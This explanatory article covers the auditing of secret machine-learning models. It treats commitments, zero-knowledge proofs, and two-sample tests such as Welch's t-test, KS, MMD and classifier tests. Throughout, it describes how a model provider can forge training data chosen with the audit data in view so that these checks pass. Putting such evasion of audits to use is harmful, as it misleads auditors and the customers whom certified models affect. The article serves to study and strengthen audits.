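# Detecting manipulated training data with distribution tests such as Welch's t-test, and why forged data can pass them

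## Why an auditor would compare training data with audit data

In an audit of a machine-learning model, an outside party checks whether the model has some property, such as being accurate or treating men and women alike. As part of the audit, the auditor can compare the model's training data with examples that people will actually give it, using a statistical test to look for signs that the two sets came from different populations.

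*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) considers an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor has to certify that the model decides more than 95% of claims correctly. The company will not show anyone the model or the claims files it was trained on, partly for privacy and partly to keep them from competitors. It also saves money each time the model denies a claim, so it has a motive to make the model behave one way in the audit and another way in daily use.

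The company is the *model provider*, and the old claims files are the *training data*. The auditor measures accuracy on the *audit data*, a separate collection of claims for which the right decision is known. *Reference data* are data that the auditor trusts to represent the real population of claims. Audit data can also serve as reference data, but only if the auditor has good reason to trust their source.

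Secrecy makes this audit awkward. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes the two older ways of auditing a model for fairness. An auditor can send queries and look at the answers, but the company can then pass off any bias as an overlooked bug. Or the company can hand over the model and training data, which lets the auditor check much more. Franzese and colleagues think firms will never agree to this in practice, since they would lose a competitive advantage and, in fields such as medicine, might break privacy law. Cryptographers have used two tools to try to make audits as thorough as those with full access, without disclosing the model or data.

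### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A *commitment* is a cryptographic string that the company computes by feeding the model's parameters and a random number into a public algorithm. The company gives this string to the auditor. The string reveals nothing about the model (a property called "hiding"), and the company cannot later find a different model that fits the same string ("binding"). The commitment lets a customer demand evidence that the decision on their claim came from the model the auditor approved. Otherwise, the company could pass the audit with one model and decide claims with another.

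A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. In the insurance case, the hidden data are the model's parameters, and the statement might be that "the model behind this commitment decides more than 95% of these 1,000 claims correctly". An honest company can always convince the auditor of a true statement, while a dishonest company has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor of a false one. Franzese and colleagues note that a proof often takes orders of magnitude more computation than the calculation itself, and they cite an earlier fairness system that needed around four minutes per query for a neural network with 130 parameters.

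### The gap between one dataset and a population

The statement in the proof has a particular list of claims written into it, and this turns out to matter a great deal. Write *h* for the model, *S* for the audit data and *n* for the number of claims in *S*. The proof establishes a bound on the error rate

error on *S* = (number of claims in *S* that *h* decides wrongly) / *n*

whereas the auditor cares about

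true error = the probability that *h* wrongly decides a new claim from the same population.

The error of the model *h* on the audit claims *S* is usually a fair estimate of its error on new customers, just as a poll of a thousand voters is usually a fair estimate of the whole electorate's views. But this requires *S* to be independent of *h*, which it isn't if the company saw the audit claims before it settled on a model. A model that had memorised those claims would have zero error on *S* but could do anything with the next customer. The zero-knowledge proof would still be valid, because the statement it proves would still be true.

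An auditor can restore independence by drawing the audit data after the company has committed to its model, but many proposed schemes do not require this. In the typical sequence that Luck and colleagues describe, the auditor sends the audit data, the company commits to a model, and then the two run the proof. They examined nine recent certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. One is a method by Zhang and colleagues for proving the accuracy of decision trees (models that sort a case through a series of yes-or-no questions). Its security definition rules out a false claim about accuracy on a given dataset. The description does not specify how the auditor obtains that dataset, and it mentions public datasets as an option, which a company can download in advance. Luck and colleagues argue that these schemes guarantee less than an auditor needs, even though their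 cryptography is not broken.

### Why testing the training data looks like a remedy

The company could also commit to its training data and prove that it trained the model on exactly those data with a standard procedure. It could then no longer write the model's parameters by hand, but it could still influence what the model learns by choosing the data.

A natural next step is to check the training data too. Suppose the insurer drew its training claims at random from the population of claims, without any knowledge of the audit data. A standard training procedure then yields a model that is independent of the audit data, so its audit score carries over to new customers, within sampling error. An auditor who cannot watch the draw can at least run a *two-sample test*, which checks whether the training data and the audit data look like draws from one distribution.

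Tools for comparing secret datasets already exist. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol for organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that want to train a model together without showing one another their records. Each party proves in zero knowledge that it has computed the required statistics correctly on its own dataset. The protocol supports standard tests, including the t-test for comparing averages and the chi-squared test for comparing histograms. In their experiments, it ran at least ten times faster than the alternatives they tried. Chang and colleagues cite clinical trials as a precedent, where official guidance recommends comparing the distributions of datasets to find discrepancies.

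Duddu, Das and colleagues wrote *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) with regulators in mind. A United States bill and the European Union's AI Act, both drafts at the time, addressed how well a training dataset represents the population. Duddu and colleagues wanted a model provider to be able to demonstrate, for example, that the share of women in its training data matches a required value, without revealing the data. In their cryptographic version, two independent servers compute the share without seeing the data in the clear, then train the model on the same data. Having the servers do the training as well prevents a dishonest provider from passing the check with one dataset and training on another.

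Both designs address cheating, and HOLMES requires each party to lock in its dataset before it learns which tests the others will run, so that no one can adjust their data to the choice of tests. This seems to offer much less protection when a party already has the dataset that its own will be compared with, because there are only a limited number of standard tests to anticipate. A more basic problem is that the argument for the remedy requires training data and audit data to be independent, while a two-sample test measures how similar they are. The difference rarely matters for honest data, but it matters a lot when the provider knows the audit data. Luck and colleagues report that such a provider can compose training data that Welch's t-test, a common test for comparing two averages, does not flag.

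### Who changed the data

An auditor who does find a difference still has to work out where it came from.

Training data and audit data may differ without anyone having manipulated them. If the insurer trained its model on claims from before a run of bad winters, those claims will differ from current ones in size and cause, and the model may perform badly as a result. This is called *natural distribution shift*. Because nobody is trying to hide it, a test has a reasonable chance of detecting it if there are enough data.

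*Data poisoning* is sabotage by an outsider. Many companies train models on data that users supply, and a user can supply corrupted examples. A fraud ring might file odd claims, hoping the next model learns to approve similar ones. The model provider is the victim; it wants an accurate model and can inspect its own data for anything suspicious. Researchers also tend to assume that the attacker controls a limited share of the data. Luck and colleagues cite a common assumption that the corrupted part is no larger than the clean part.

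With *manipulation by the model provider*, the roles are reversed. The provider is the attacker, and the auditor has to defend without seeing the model or the training data. The provider can also corrupt any share of the data, even all of it. Defences against poisoning do not transfer easily. The auditor can tell the insurer to run a filter that removes suspicious records, but an insurer that planted those records will leave the filter off. *Forged training data* are data that the provider composes so that the model behaves well in the audit and differently elsewhere. Franzese and colleagues used "data forging" in this sense in 2024, for a provider that builds an "easy" dataset on which its model meets a fairness requirement that it fails with real clients.

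"Data forging" also refers to a proposed attack on training logs, in which a model's owner replaces the examples recorded for each training step with others that produce nearly the same parameters, in order to claim that the model never learned from, say, a copyrighted text. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, recomputed such logs and found existing attempts detectable, because the substitutes left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding noise. However, a verifier without the original hardware will struggle to determine how much noise is ordinary. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports their finding with a proof that, under a mild assumption about the data, a randomly drawn example will almost never work as a substitute.

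### What a hypothesis test can tell the auditor

Two samples drawn honestly from the same population rarely match exactly. If the average claim is 2,100 euros in the training data and 2,180 in the audit data, the auditor needs a way to judge whether chance alone could explain the 80-euro gap.

The usual method starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the auditor tries to reject. Here the claim is that the two distributions, or at least their averages, are equal. The auditor summarizes the difference between the samples as a single number, the test statistic, and calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a value at least that large if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. A p-value of 0.01 means that a gap at least this large would turn up in one honest comparison out of a hundred. People very often misread it as a 1% chance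 that the insurer is honest. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts a version of this misreading first in its list of 25 misinterpretations.

Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses a *significance level*, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. This level is the share of honest providers that the auditor is prepared to flag by mistake. The *power* of the test is the probability of flagging a real difference of a given size, and it depends heavily on the number of records. Suppose women file 60% of claims in the population but only 50% in the source of the training data. With 100 records on each side, a standard test at the 5% level has a power of about 30%, so it usually misses this rather large difference. With 1,000 records on each side, the power is above 99%.

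An auditor who runs the smaller test and gets a p-value of 0.3 has therefore learned very little. The result doesn't justify writing "no difference found" in the report or treating the training data as representative, because conventional p-value analysis can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, as *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example with heart rates in two small groups of people. Welch's t-test gave a p-value of 0.28, which many papers would report as "heart rate did not differ". But the data were also too limited to rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute, the margin chosen as negligible for the example, so the correct conclusion was that the result was inconclusive.

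If "not rejected" counts as a pass, a provider does better by handing over fewer records, which is a bad property for an audit. Tomek and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing*, which requires evidence that the averages are close. The auditor first decides what difference is too small to matter, perhaps 50 euros in the average claim. The auditor then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is above +50 and that it is below −50, and treats the averages as equivalent only if both are rejected. With too few records, the auditor can't reject both and so can't certify the data. There is no general rule for choosing the margin.

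It also helps to report the estimated difference with a *confidence interval*, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. The 2026 systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain an interval is.

A dishonest provider is still a problem for these tests. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value depends on all the assumptions behind it, including how people collected and selected the data. A small p-value does not show which assumption failed, so the auditor cannot use it to separate a run of bad winters from a fraud ring or a dishonest insurer. A large p-value may mean only that somebody broke the sampling protocol, as an insurer does when it picks its training records with the comparison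 in mind. An equivalence test relies on the same assumption about sampling.

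## How Welch's t-test compares two datasets

Welch's t-test compares the mean of one numerical column in two datasets, for example the age of claimants in the training data and in the audit data. It measures the gap between the two means against the gap that chance alone would usually produce. It needs only the size, mean and variance of each sample, which makes it convenient for audits of secret data, where every extra calculation adds time.

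### The calculation

Call the audit data sample 1 and the training data sample 2. The auditor first computes each sample's mean, and then its variance *v*, which is the average squared distance of the records from their own mean (dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, a small correction for having estimated the mean from the same records). The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. The test statistic is

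*t* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

The denominator is the *standard error* of the difference, roughly the gap you would expect between the means of two samples of these sizes if their populations had the same mean. Each sample contributes its variance divided by its number of records, so larger samples give a smaller standard error. A *t* of 2 means the observed gap is twice the standard error.

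The auditor then needs to know how large *t* must be before chance becomes an implausible explanation. If the population means are equal, *t* approximately follows a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. The fewer records there are behind the variance estimates, the heavier the tails. The *degrees of freedom* express this as a number, which Welch's test gets from the Welch–Satterthwaite formula:

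df = (*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)² / [ (*v*₁/*n*₁)²/(*n*₁ − 1) + (*v*₂/*n*₂)²/(*n*₂ − 1) ]

Finally, the auditor looks up the *critical value* for that number of degrees of freedom. For a test at the 5% level that flags gaps in either direction, the critical value is 2.23 with 10 degrees of freedom, 1.98 with 100, and 1.96 with very many. The test flags the data if *t*, ignoring its sign, exceeds the critical value.

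### Why Welch dropped the assumption of equal variances

The older Student's t-test assumes that both populations have the same variance. It pools the two sample variances into one estimate, weighted by the number of records, which can badly distort the result when the variances differ and one sample is much larger. Suppose the standard deviation of age is 18 years among 1,000 audit claimants and 9 years among 50,000 training claimants. The pooled estimate comes almost entirely from the training data, so it greatly understates the uncertainty in the audit mean, which is the less certain of the two. Student's test at the 5% level would flag about 31% of comparisons in which the two populations have the same average age. If the standard deviations were swapped, it would flag almost none of them, but it would also miss many real differences.

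In 1947, Bernard Lewis Welch published an alternative that keeps the two variances separate, as in the formula above. The resulting *t* does not follow a t-distribution exactly, because its true distribution depends on the unknown ratio of the two variances. The formula for the degrees of freedom gives a t-distribution that is a good approximation unless the samples are very small.

Welch's test is safer than Student's for a claim about averages. A rejection by Student's test might come from a difference in spread, so an auditor who reports that "the training claimants are older" could be wrong. An auditor who is only testing whether the two distributions are equal may not need Welch's test, because equal distributions have equal variances, so Student's assumption holds whenever the null hypothesis does.

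### What the test still assumes

The ages do not need to follow a bell curve, as long as the samples are large enough that their *means* approximately do. A thousand ages are plenty. Claim sizes are harder to compare because a few very large claims can dominate the mean, so the auditor may prefer to compare the logarithms of the claims.

It matters more that the records within each sample are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer had 1,000 real claims and copied each 50 times to fill a training file of 50,000 rows. The formula would overstate the precision of the training mean, which rests on only 1,000 claims. With 1,000 audit rows, the test would wrongly flag about 16% of such files instead of 5%. Several claims from one household cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

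The two samples should also be independent of each other. In general, the variance of the gap between two means is

*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂ − 2 × (covariance of the two means)

where the covariance is positive if the means tend to be high or low together. Welch's formula leaves out the last term, which is fine if nobody used one sample to choose the other. But if the provider picks training records while looking at the audit data, it can make the training mean follow the audit mean as closely as it likes. The gap then no longer tells the auditor anything about the population, and no choice of critical value repairs this. This is how the forged training data that Luck and colleagues describe can pass on every feature, at any significance level.

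### A worked example

Even with honest sampling, the test misses quite a lot. Take 1,000 audit rows and 50,000 training rows, with a standard deviation in age of 18 years in both. (The numbers in these examples are calculations from the formulas, not measurements from a real audit.) The standard error is

√(18²/1,000 + 18²/50,000) = √(0.324 + 0.00648) ≈ 0.575 years

With about 1,039 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 1.96, so the test flags the data if the average ages differ by more than roughly 1.13 years. A difference of 1.0 year gives a *t* of about 1.74, which passes, while a difference of 1.2 years gives about 2.09, which is flagged.

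The 95% confidence interval for the 1.0-year gap runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 years, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 2 years. The same data would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 years but fail one with a margin of 1.5 years.

The difference that the test can find *reliably* is larger than 1.13 years. If the true difference sits exactly on the boundary, the observed gap falls short of it half the time. For a power of 80%, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out:

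(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.575 ≈ 1.6 years

The smaller sample sets the limit here. Almost all of the standard error comes from the 1,000 audit rows, so more training rows barely help:

| Audit rows | Training rows | Standard error (years) | Difference found with 80% power (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.62 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.57 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | unlimited | 0.57 | 1.60 |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 0.41 | 1.15 |
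| 4,000 | 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

An auditor who wants a sharper test should therefore collect more audit data, which is usually the expensive part.

The test is also weak when a change affects only some of the rows. Suppose 2,500 claimants, 5% of the training rows, are made 18 years older, which is one standard deviation. The average age rises by only 0.9 years because the other 47,500 rows are unchanged, and the test has only about a 35% chance of detecting the change.

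### Testing many features

The auditor can repeat the test for each feature in a claims file. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 and 0, the mean is the share of ones. The auditor splits a feature with several categories, such as the cause of the damage, into one yes-or-no feature per category.

The trouble is that false alarms add up. With 20 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance that an honest dataset gets at least one flag is

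1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature's test then has a significance level of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5% even if the features are correlated. But the critical value rises from 1.96 to about 3.03, and the age difference that the test can detect with 80% power rises from 1.6 to 2.2 years. The power to detect the 2,500 altered claimants drops from 35% to about 7%.

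Holm's method is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. This keeps the same guarantee and can flag more features. However, the threshold for the smallest p-value is unchanged, so the method makes no difference to an auditor who only wants to know whether anything is wrong.

Each feature tested gives another chance to spot a difference but weakens the test on each of the others. An auditor with a specific suspicion, say about claimants' ages, therefore does better by naming a few features in advance than by testing everything in the file.

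### Testing the spread with Levene's test

Two datasets can have the same average age even though one contains far fewer young and old people. Welch's test isn't designed to detect this difference in spread, so an auditor can use Levene's test. The auditor replaces each age with its absolute distance from the mean of its own sample, then compares the average distances. With two samples, this amounts to running Student's t-test on the distances. A common variant, the Brown–Forsythe test, uses distances from the median, which works better for skewed data such as claim sizes.

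Suppose the standard deviation of age is 18 years in the audit data and 15 in the training data, with equal means and roughly bell-shaped distributions. The average distance from the mean is then about 14.4 years in the audit data and 12.0 in the training data. With 1,000 and 50,000 rows, the statistic is about 8, far beyond any usual critical value.

The F-test is an older way to compare spreads, using the ratio of the two variances. It relies heavily on the data being bell-shaped, and can reject equal variances merely because the data are not. This makes Levene's test the better default for raw claims data. If the auditor runs both Welch's and Levene's tests on 20 features, the correction has to cover 40 tests.

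### Equal averages, opposite rules

Even if every mean and variance matches, the datasets may teach a model opposite things. The *label* of a claim is the right decision about it, here "approve" or "deny". Consider two datasets of 1,000 claims each, with a single feature that records whether a storm caused the damage:

| Type of claim | Label | Audit data | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Approve | 400 | 100 |
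| Storm | Deny | 100 | 400 |
| Other | Approve | 100 | 400 |
| Other | Deny | 400 | 100 |

In each dataset, half the claims are storm claims and half deserve approval. If storm claims count as 1 and others as 0, storm status has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 in both datasets, and so do the labels. Welch's test therefore gives *t* = 0 for both storm status and the labels. But a model trained on the right-hand column would learn to deny storm claims and approve the others, so it would decide 800 of the 1,000 audit claims wrongly.

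In this case an accuracy audit would expose the model. The auditor can also catch the problem in the data by *conditioning on the label*, that is, comparing approved claims only with approved claims and denied claims only with denied claims. Storm claims make up 80% of the approved claims in the audit data and 20% in the training data. This difference gives a *t* of about 24.

Splitting the data reduces the test's power. If 20% of claims deserve denial, the auditor has 200 audit rows and 10,000 training rows for comparing those claims. Before any correction for multiple testing, the age difference that Welch's test can detect with 80% power rises from 1.6 years to about 3.6. Splitting also doubles the number of tests.

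Label-conditional tests still compare one feature at a time. Suppose each claim has two features, its cause (storm or other) and the customer type (new or old), with 250 claims for each of the four combinations. In the audit data, the right decision is to approve storm claims from new customers and other claims from old customers, and to deny the rest. In the training data, every label is reversed. In both datasets, half of the approved claims are storm claims and half come from new customers, and the same is true of the denied claims. Every label-conditional test therefore gives *t* = 0, even though claims with the same features always have opposite labels in the two datasets. To detect the reversal, the auditor has to compare combinations of features, as some tests of whole distributions do.

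### HOLMES: testing data that stay secret

Welch's t-test uses only the size, mean and variance of each sample, so most of the computation involves one party's data at a time. In HOLMES, a protocol by Chang and colleagues, each party therefore proves its own mean and variance in zero knowledge. The parties then enter these numbers into a *secure multi-party computation*, which calculates jointly on secret inputs and reveals only the output, in this case a pass or a fail.

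A party might try to use one dataset for the proof and another for the joint computation. HOLMES prevents this with a consistency check. Once everyone has loaded their data, the parties draw a random number and compute a weighted sum of all the records, using the number's powers as weights. They then check that both copies of the data give the same total, since two different datasets would almost never do so.

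The protocol also supports the z-test (for means when the variances are known), the F-test, and chi-squared tests that compare one or several attributes with a public distribution, such as census data. It doesn't list Levene's test. Range checks can catch impossible values, like an age above 200.

HOLMES uses Welch's statistic and degrees of freedom. Beyond 100 degrees of freedom, it sets the critical value at 1.645, which belongs to a one-sided test at the 5% level. As written, the formula checks only whether the first mean is too far above the second. In the age example, a first mean 1.0 year higher than the second would fail, since 1.74 exceeds 1.645, but a first mean lower by any amount would pass. An auditor would want to use a two-sided test with a threshold of 1.96.

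The security guarantee holds for any party that follows the protocol, even if all the others collude and cheat. The checks are also fast. Chang and colleagues tested them in a scenario where two banks, each with 41,188 records and 21 attributes, compare telemarketing data before training a model together. The whole set of checks took 29.19 seconds. Of that, the t-test on call duration took 0.12 seconds, including the proofs of the means and variances, and a joint comparison of age, job, marital status and education took 22.3 seconds.

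HOLMES can also run its tests on a random subset of the records, drawn after the data are loaded. Chang and colleagues leave open when this is worth the loss of accuracy. It seems worthwhile when there are few audit rows and many training rows. In the age example, testing 5,000 of the 50,000 training rows would raise the detectable difference only from 1.61 to 1.75 years.

They also measured how much damage to a dataset their tests can detect. They simulated 40,000 values with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10, split them into two halves, and raised randomly chosen values in one half by 1. The t-test detected a difference once they had changed about 10% of the values. This seems better than expected, because raising 10% of the values by 1 moves the mean by only 0.1, about one standard error for samples of this size, and a t-test usually doesn't detect a gap that small. Most likely,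 the two halves already differed a little by chance. Chang and colleagues saw the effect of such a starting gap in real marketing data. If the undamaged half happens to have the higher mean, the first changes bring the means closer together and the p-value rises. The damage was also random, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes that someone has chosen with the test in mind.

A pass shows only that the data each party loaded satisfy the tests the parties chose, not that the data are genuine. HOLMES does not cover which tests to choose. Each result also leaks a little information. Someone who can run unlimited tests can find a secret mean by trying one value after another, so Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests or agreeing on a list of permitted ones. An auditor with many features to check may run into these limits.

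Since HOLMES is built for joint training, an insurer that trained its model alone would have to prove separately that it used the tested data. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a proof of this kind took the trainer up to about 3 seconds per training step on a dataset of credit card clients, with up to 256 records per step. The paper left open the problem of ensuring a consistent commitment to the data.

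### Proving the share of one group

Duddu and colleagues address a narrower question, whether the share of one group in the training data matches a required value that both sides know. The auditor compares a count with a fixed number instead of running a two-sample test, so there is no sampling error to allow for and no p-value. Duddu and colleagues tested this on the share of women or of white people in census data and the share of girls and women in a set of hand X-rays. They also tested one property that is not a share, the average number of links per paper in a citation network.

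In the cryptographic version, the provider splits every number in its data into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and sends one part to each of the two servers. The auditor has to trust the servers to follow the protocol, and the provider has to trust them not to combine their parts. Duddu and colleagues suggest that two companies could run the servers, since data protection law would forbid them to share the data. The provider and auditor could instead run the computation between themselves, without the servers, but with the efficient protocols a dishonest provider could turn a fail into a pass, and protocols that prevent this are much less efficient.

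Checking the share takes little time or data transfer, but training the model on split data takes a lot of both. For a single provider, training took between 1,081 and 2,110 seconds (18 to 35 minutes), and the servers exchanged between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes, even though the models were small. The one for census data had hidden layers of just 32, 16 and 8 units.

Duddu and colleagues also tried to avoid most of this work by inferring the share from the finished model. The auditor trains many models on datasets with known shares, then trains a classifier to recognise the required share from the parameters in a model's first layer. The provider must show the auditor its model, and the method works well only for extreme shares. The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of the models that missed the requirement. On census data, it then recognised all the models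 trained only on men or only on women. When the required share was about half (40, 50 or 60% women), it accepted only 13% of the models that met the requirement.

A dishonest provider can also alter the first layer to mislead the classifier. Training the classifier on altered models cut wrong acceptances from 100% to zero for the citation network, but on census data it still accepted about 35% of the altered models in the worst cases. Duddu and colleagues conclude that this training solves the problem, but 35% seems too high for an audit where the provider has a motive to cheat.

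The final proposal combines the two methods. The auditor runs the classifier first, and a rejected provider can ask for the cryptographic check. This corrects wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances, because a wrongly accepted provider will not appeal. Alternatively, the auditor can accept more providers at first and run the cryptographic check on a random sample of them.

Passing the cryptographic check certifies that the model was trained on a dataset with the required share of women, but not that the provider collected the records from real people or that the labels are right. Duddu and colleagues argue that a provider does no harm by submitting a different dataset from its real one, because the resulting model still comes from data with the required share. That is true for the property they want to certify, but an auditor worried about forged training data needs more, because every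 label could be wrong without changing the share of women.

Other approaches differ mainly in efficiency and in whom the auditor has to trust. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods as often too narrow, inefficient or inaccurate, and instead uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they ran. The auditor then has to trust the hardware, which the earlier work had ruled out because attackers can sometimes extract secrets from it indirectly. Such an environment can prove that a program calculated a share or a *t* correctly, but the provider still chooses the input data.

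## Tests of whole distributions, and the limits they share

Welch's t-test misses any difference that leaves the averages unchanged. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of difference to expect can instead use a test that compares whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and Wasserstein distance are easiest to apply to one column at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy and classifier tests handle many columns together, so they can detect training data in which every label has been reversed, even if each column looks normal on its own.

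### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

This test takes one numerical column from each dataset, such as the claimants' ages. For every age *x*, the auditor works out the share of audit claimants who are that age or younger, *F*₁(*x*), and the same share for the training claimants, *F*₂(*x*). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

*D* = largest value of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| over all *x*

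Suppose the audit ages follow a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 18 years, while half the training claimants are 27 and the other half are 63. The training ages also have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 18, so Welch's test gives a *t* close to zero. But only 16% of the audit claimants are 27 or younger, compared with 50% of the training claimants, so *D* is about 0.34.

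At the 5% level, the test rejects if *D* exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), which is 0.043 for 1,000 audit rows and 50,000 training rows. The same threshold works for any continuous distribution, including skewed ones.

The test is weak at the extremes because both shares start at 0 and end at 1, which leaves little room for a gap among the very youngest or oldest claimants. It also doesn't measure how far a value has moved. If 1% of claims rise from 2,000 to 100,000 euros, *D* changes by at most 0.01. In the earlier example, where 2,500 claimants (5% of the training rows) became 18 years older, the underlying distance is only 0.019, less than half the threshold.

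### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one dataset would have to move, on average, to match those in the other. If the datasets have equally many rows, the auditor sorts both columns, pairs the values row by row, and averages the absolute differences. Whether or not the sizes match, the distance equals the area between the curves *F*₁ and *F*₂, whereas *D* is the greatest vertical gap between them. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) traces a chain of connections between tests, from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to maximum mean discrepancy.

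The distance is measured in the column's own units. In the example with ages 27 and 63, it is about 9.6 years. The claims that rose to 100,000 euros add 980 euros to the distance, so it reacts strongly to a few extreme values. A few extreme claims can also produce a large distance between two honest samples, and a real difference then has to be bigger to stand out.

The auditor usually runs a *permutation test*, because no single threshold suits every column. The auditor pools all the rows, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes the distance between the groups. After 999 random splits, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that both datasets come from the same distribution if the real distance ranks in the top 5% of the 1,000 values. If the hypothesis is true, the real split is equivalent to another random split, so the false alarm rate stays at or below 5%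 for any number of rows.

With several columns, the auditor has to decide how many euros count as much as one year of age, and chance differences between samples shrink only slowly as the number of rows grows. One remedy is to project the rows onto many random lines and average the distances along them. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) combines this "sliced" distance with a permutation test, since tests based on such distances often lack guarantees for finite samples.

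### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a *kernel*, a formula that gives each pair of rows a similarity score. A common choice is exp(−distance²/σ), which is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The *bandwidth* σ determines how quickly it falls. The test compares average similarities:

MMD² = (average similarity within the audit data) + (average similarity within the training data) − 2 × (average similarity between an audit row and a training row)

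If the two distributions are the same, rows are as similar across the datasets as within them, and MMD is zero apart from sampling noise. For suitable kernels, including the one above, MMD is zero *only* if the distributions are the same.

For example, this detects the reversed labels with a simple kernel that scores 1 if two claims agree in cause, customer type and label, and 0 otherwise. In each dataset, the claims are split equally among four combinations of these three columns, so the average similarity within a dataset is 1/4. No combination appears in both datasets, so the average similarity between them is 0. MMD² is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 − 0 = 0.5.

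The test's results depend heavily on the bandwidth. If it is wide, the kernel treats fairly close rows as nearly identical, and the test misses changes confined to a narrow range of values. If it is very narrow, nearly every pair of rows scores close to 0, which leaves little to compare. Many auditors would use the median distance between rows as the bandwidth. The calculation is also slow for large datasets, because 51,000 rows form about 1.3 billion pairs.

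### Classifier two-sample tests

The auditor can also train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If they come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing on rows it hasn't seen.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure in five steps. The auditor labels each audit row 0 and each training row 1, using equal numbers of both. With 1,000 audit rows and 50,000 training rows, a classifier could score 98% by classifying every row as training. The auditor then shuffles the rows and splits them into two parts, trains the classifier on one part, measures its accuracy on the other, and calculates a p-value for that accuracy. If both sets of rows come from the same distribution, the accuracy is approximately normally distributed around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* held-out rows.

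With 1,000 held-out rows, the test at the 5% level flags any accuracy above 52.6%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% exceeds that threshold about 94% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 52% about 35%. A flexible classifier can find more complicated patterns but needs more rows for training, which leaves fewer for the test.

The choice of classifier determines which differences the test misses. If the label is included as a column, a decision tree could perfectly separate the datasets with reversed labels, but logistic regression could barely separate them because it only adds up a weighted value for each column.

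In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed distribution that had the same mean and variance. A variant of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best on this single column of data, closely followed by a small neural network. In another experiment, they tried to distinguish conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning. The network detected the difference in every run with 216 held-out examples, while the standard MMD test detected it in about 91% of runs.

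The classifier also helps the auditor understand a rejection, because the rows it classifies most confidently show where the datasets differ. The difference may be trivial. If the insurer rounds its claims to whole euros and the audit data include cents, the classifier can label nearly every row correctly even if nobody manipulated the data.

Its accuracy has a ceiling that depends on the *total variation distance* between the distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and the best possible accuracy is

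1/2 + (total variation distance)/2

If the provider has altered 5% of a dataset, its total variation distance from honest data is at most 0.05, so even the best possible classifier can tell the two apart with at most 52.5% accuracy. With 1,000 held-out rows, a test based on that accuracy would miss the change more than half the time.

### How often the tests detect a shift

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early comparison of these methods on images. They altered part of the test images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) by adding noise, rotating or zooming the images, or removing some from one class. They then tried to detect the change using between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set, and repeated each experiment on five random splits.

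In the best method, Rabanser and colleagues ran the images through a classifier trained to recognise the digits or objects, then applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of its output scores, with a Bonferroni correction. To their surprise, testing the scores one by one worked about as well as testing them jointly with MMD. A classifier trained instead to tell the two datasets apart did badly with 100 images or fewer but largely caught up with more data.

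The share of altered images mattered a lot. These are the detection rates of the best method, averaged over the different kinds of change:

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

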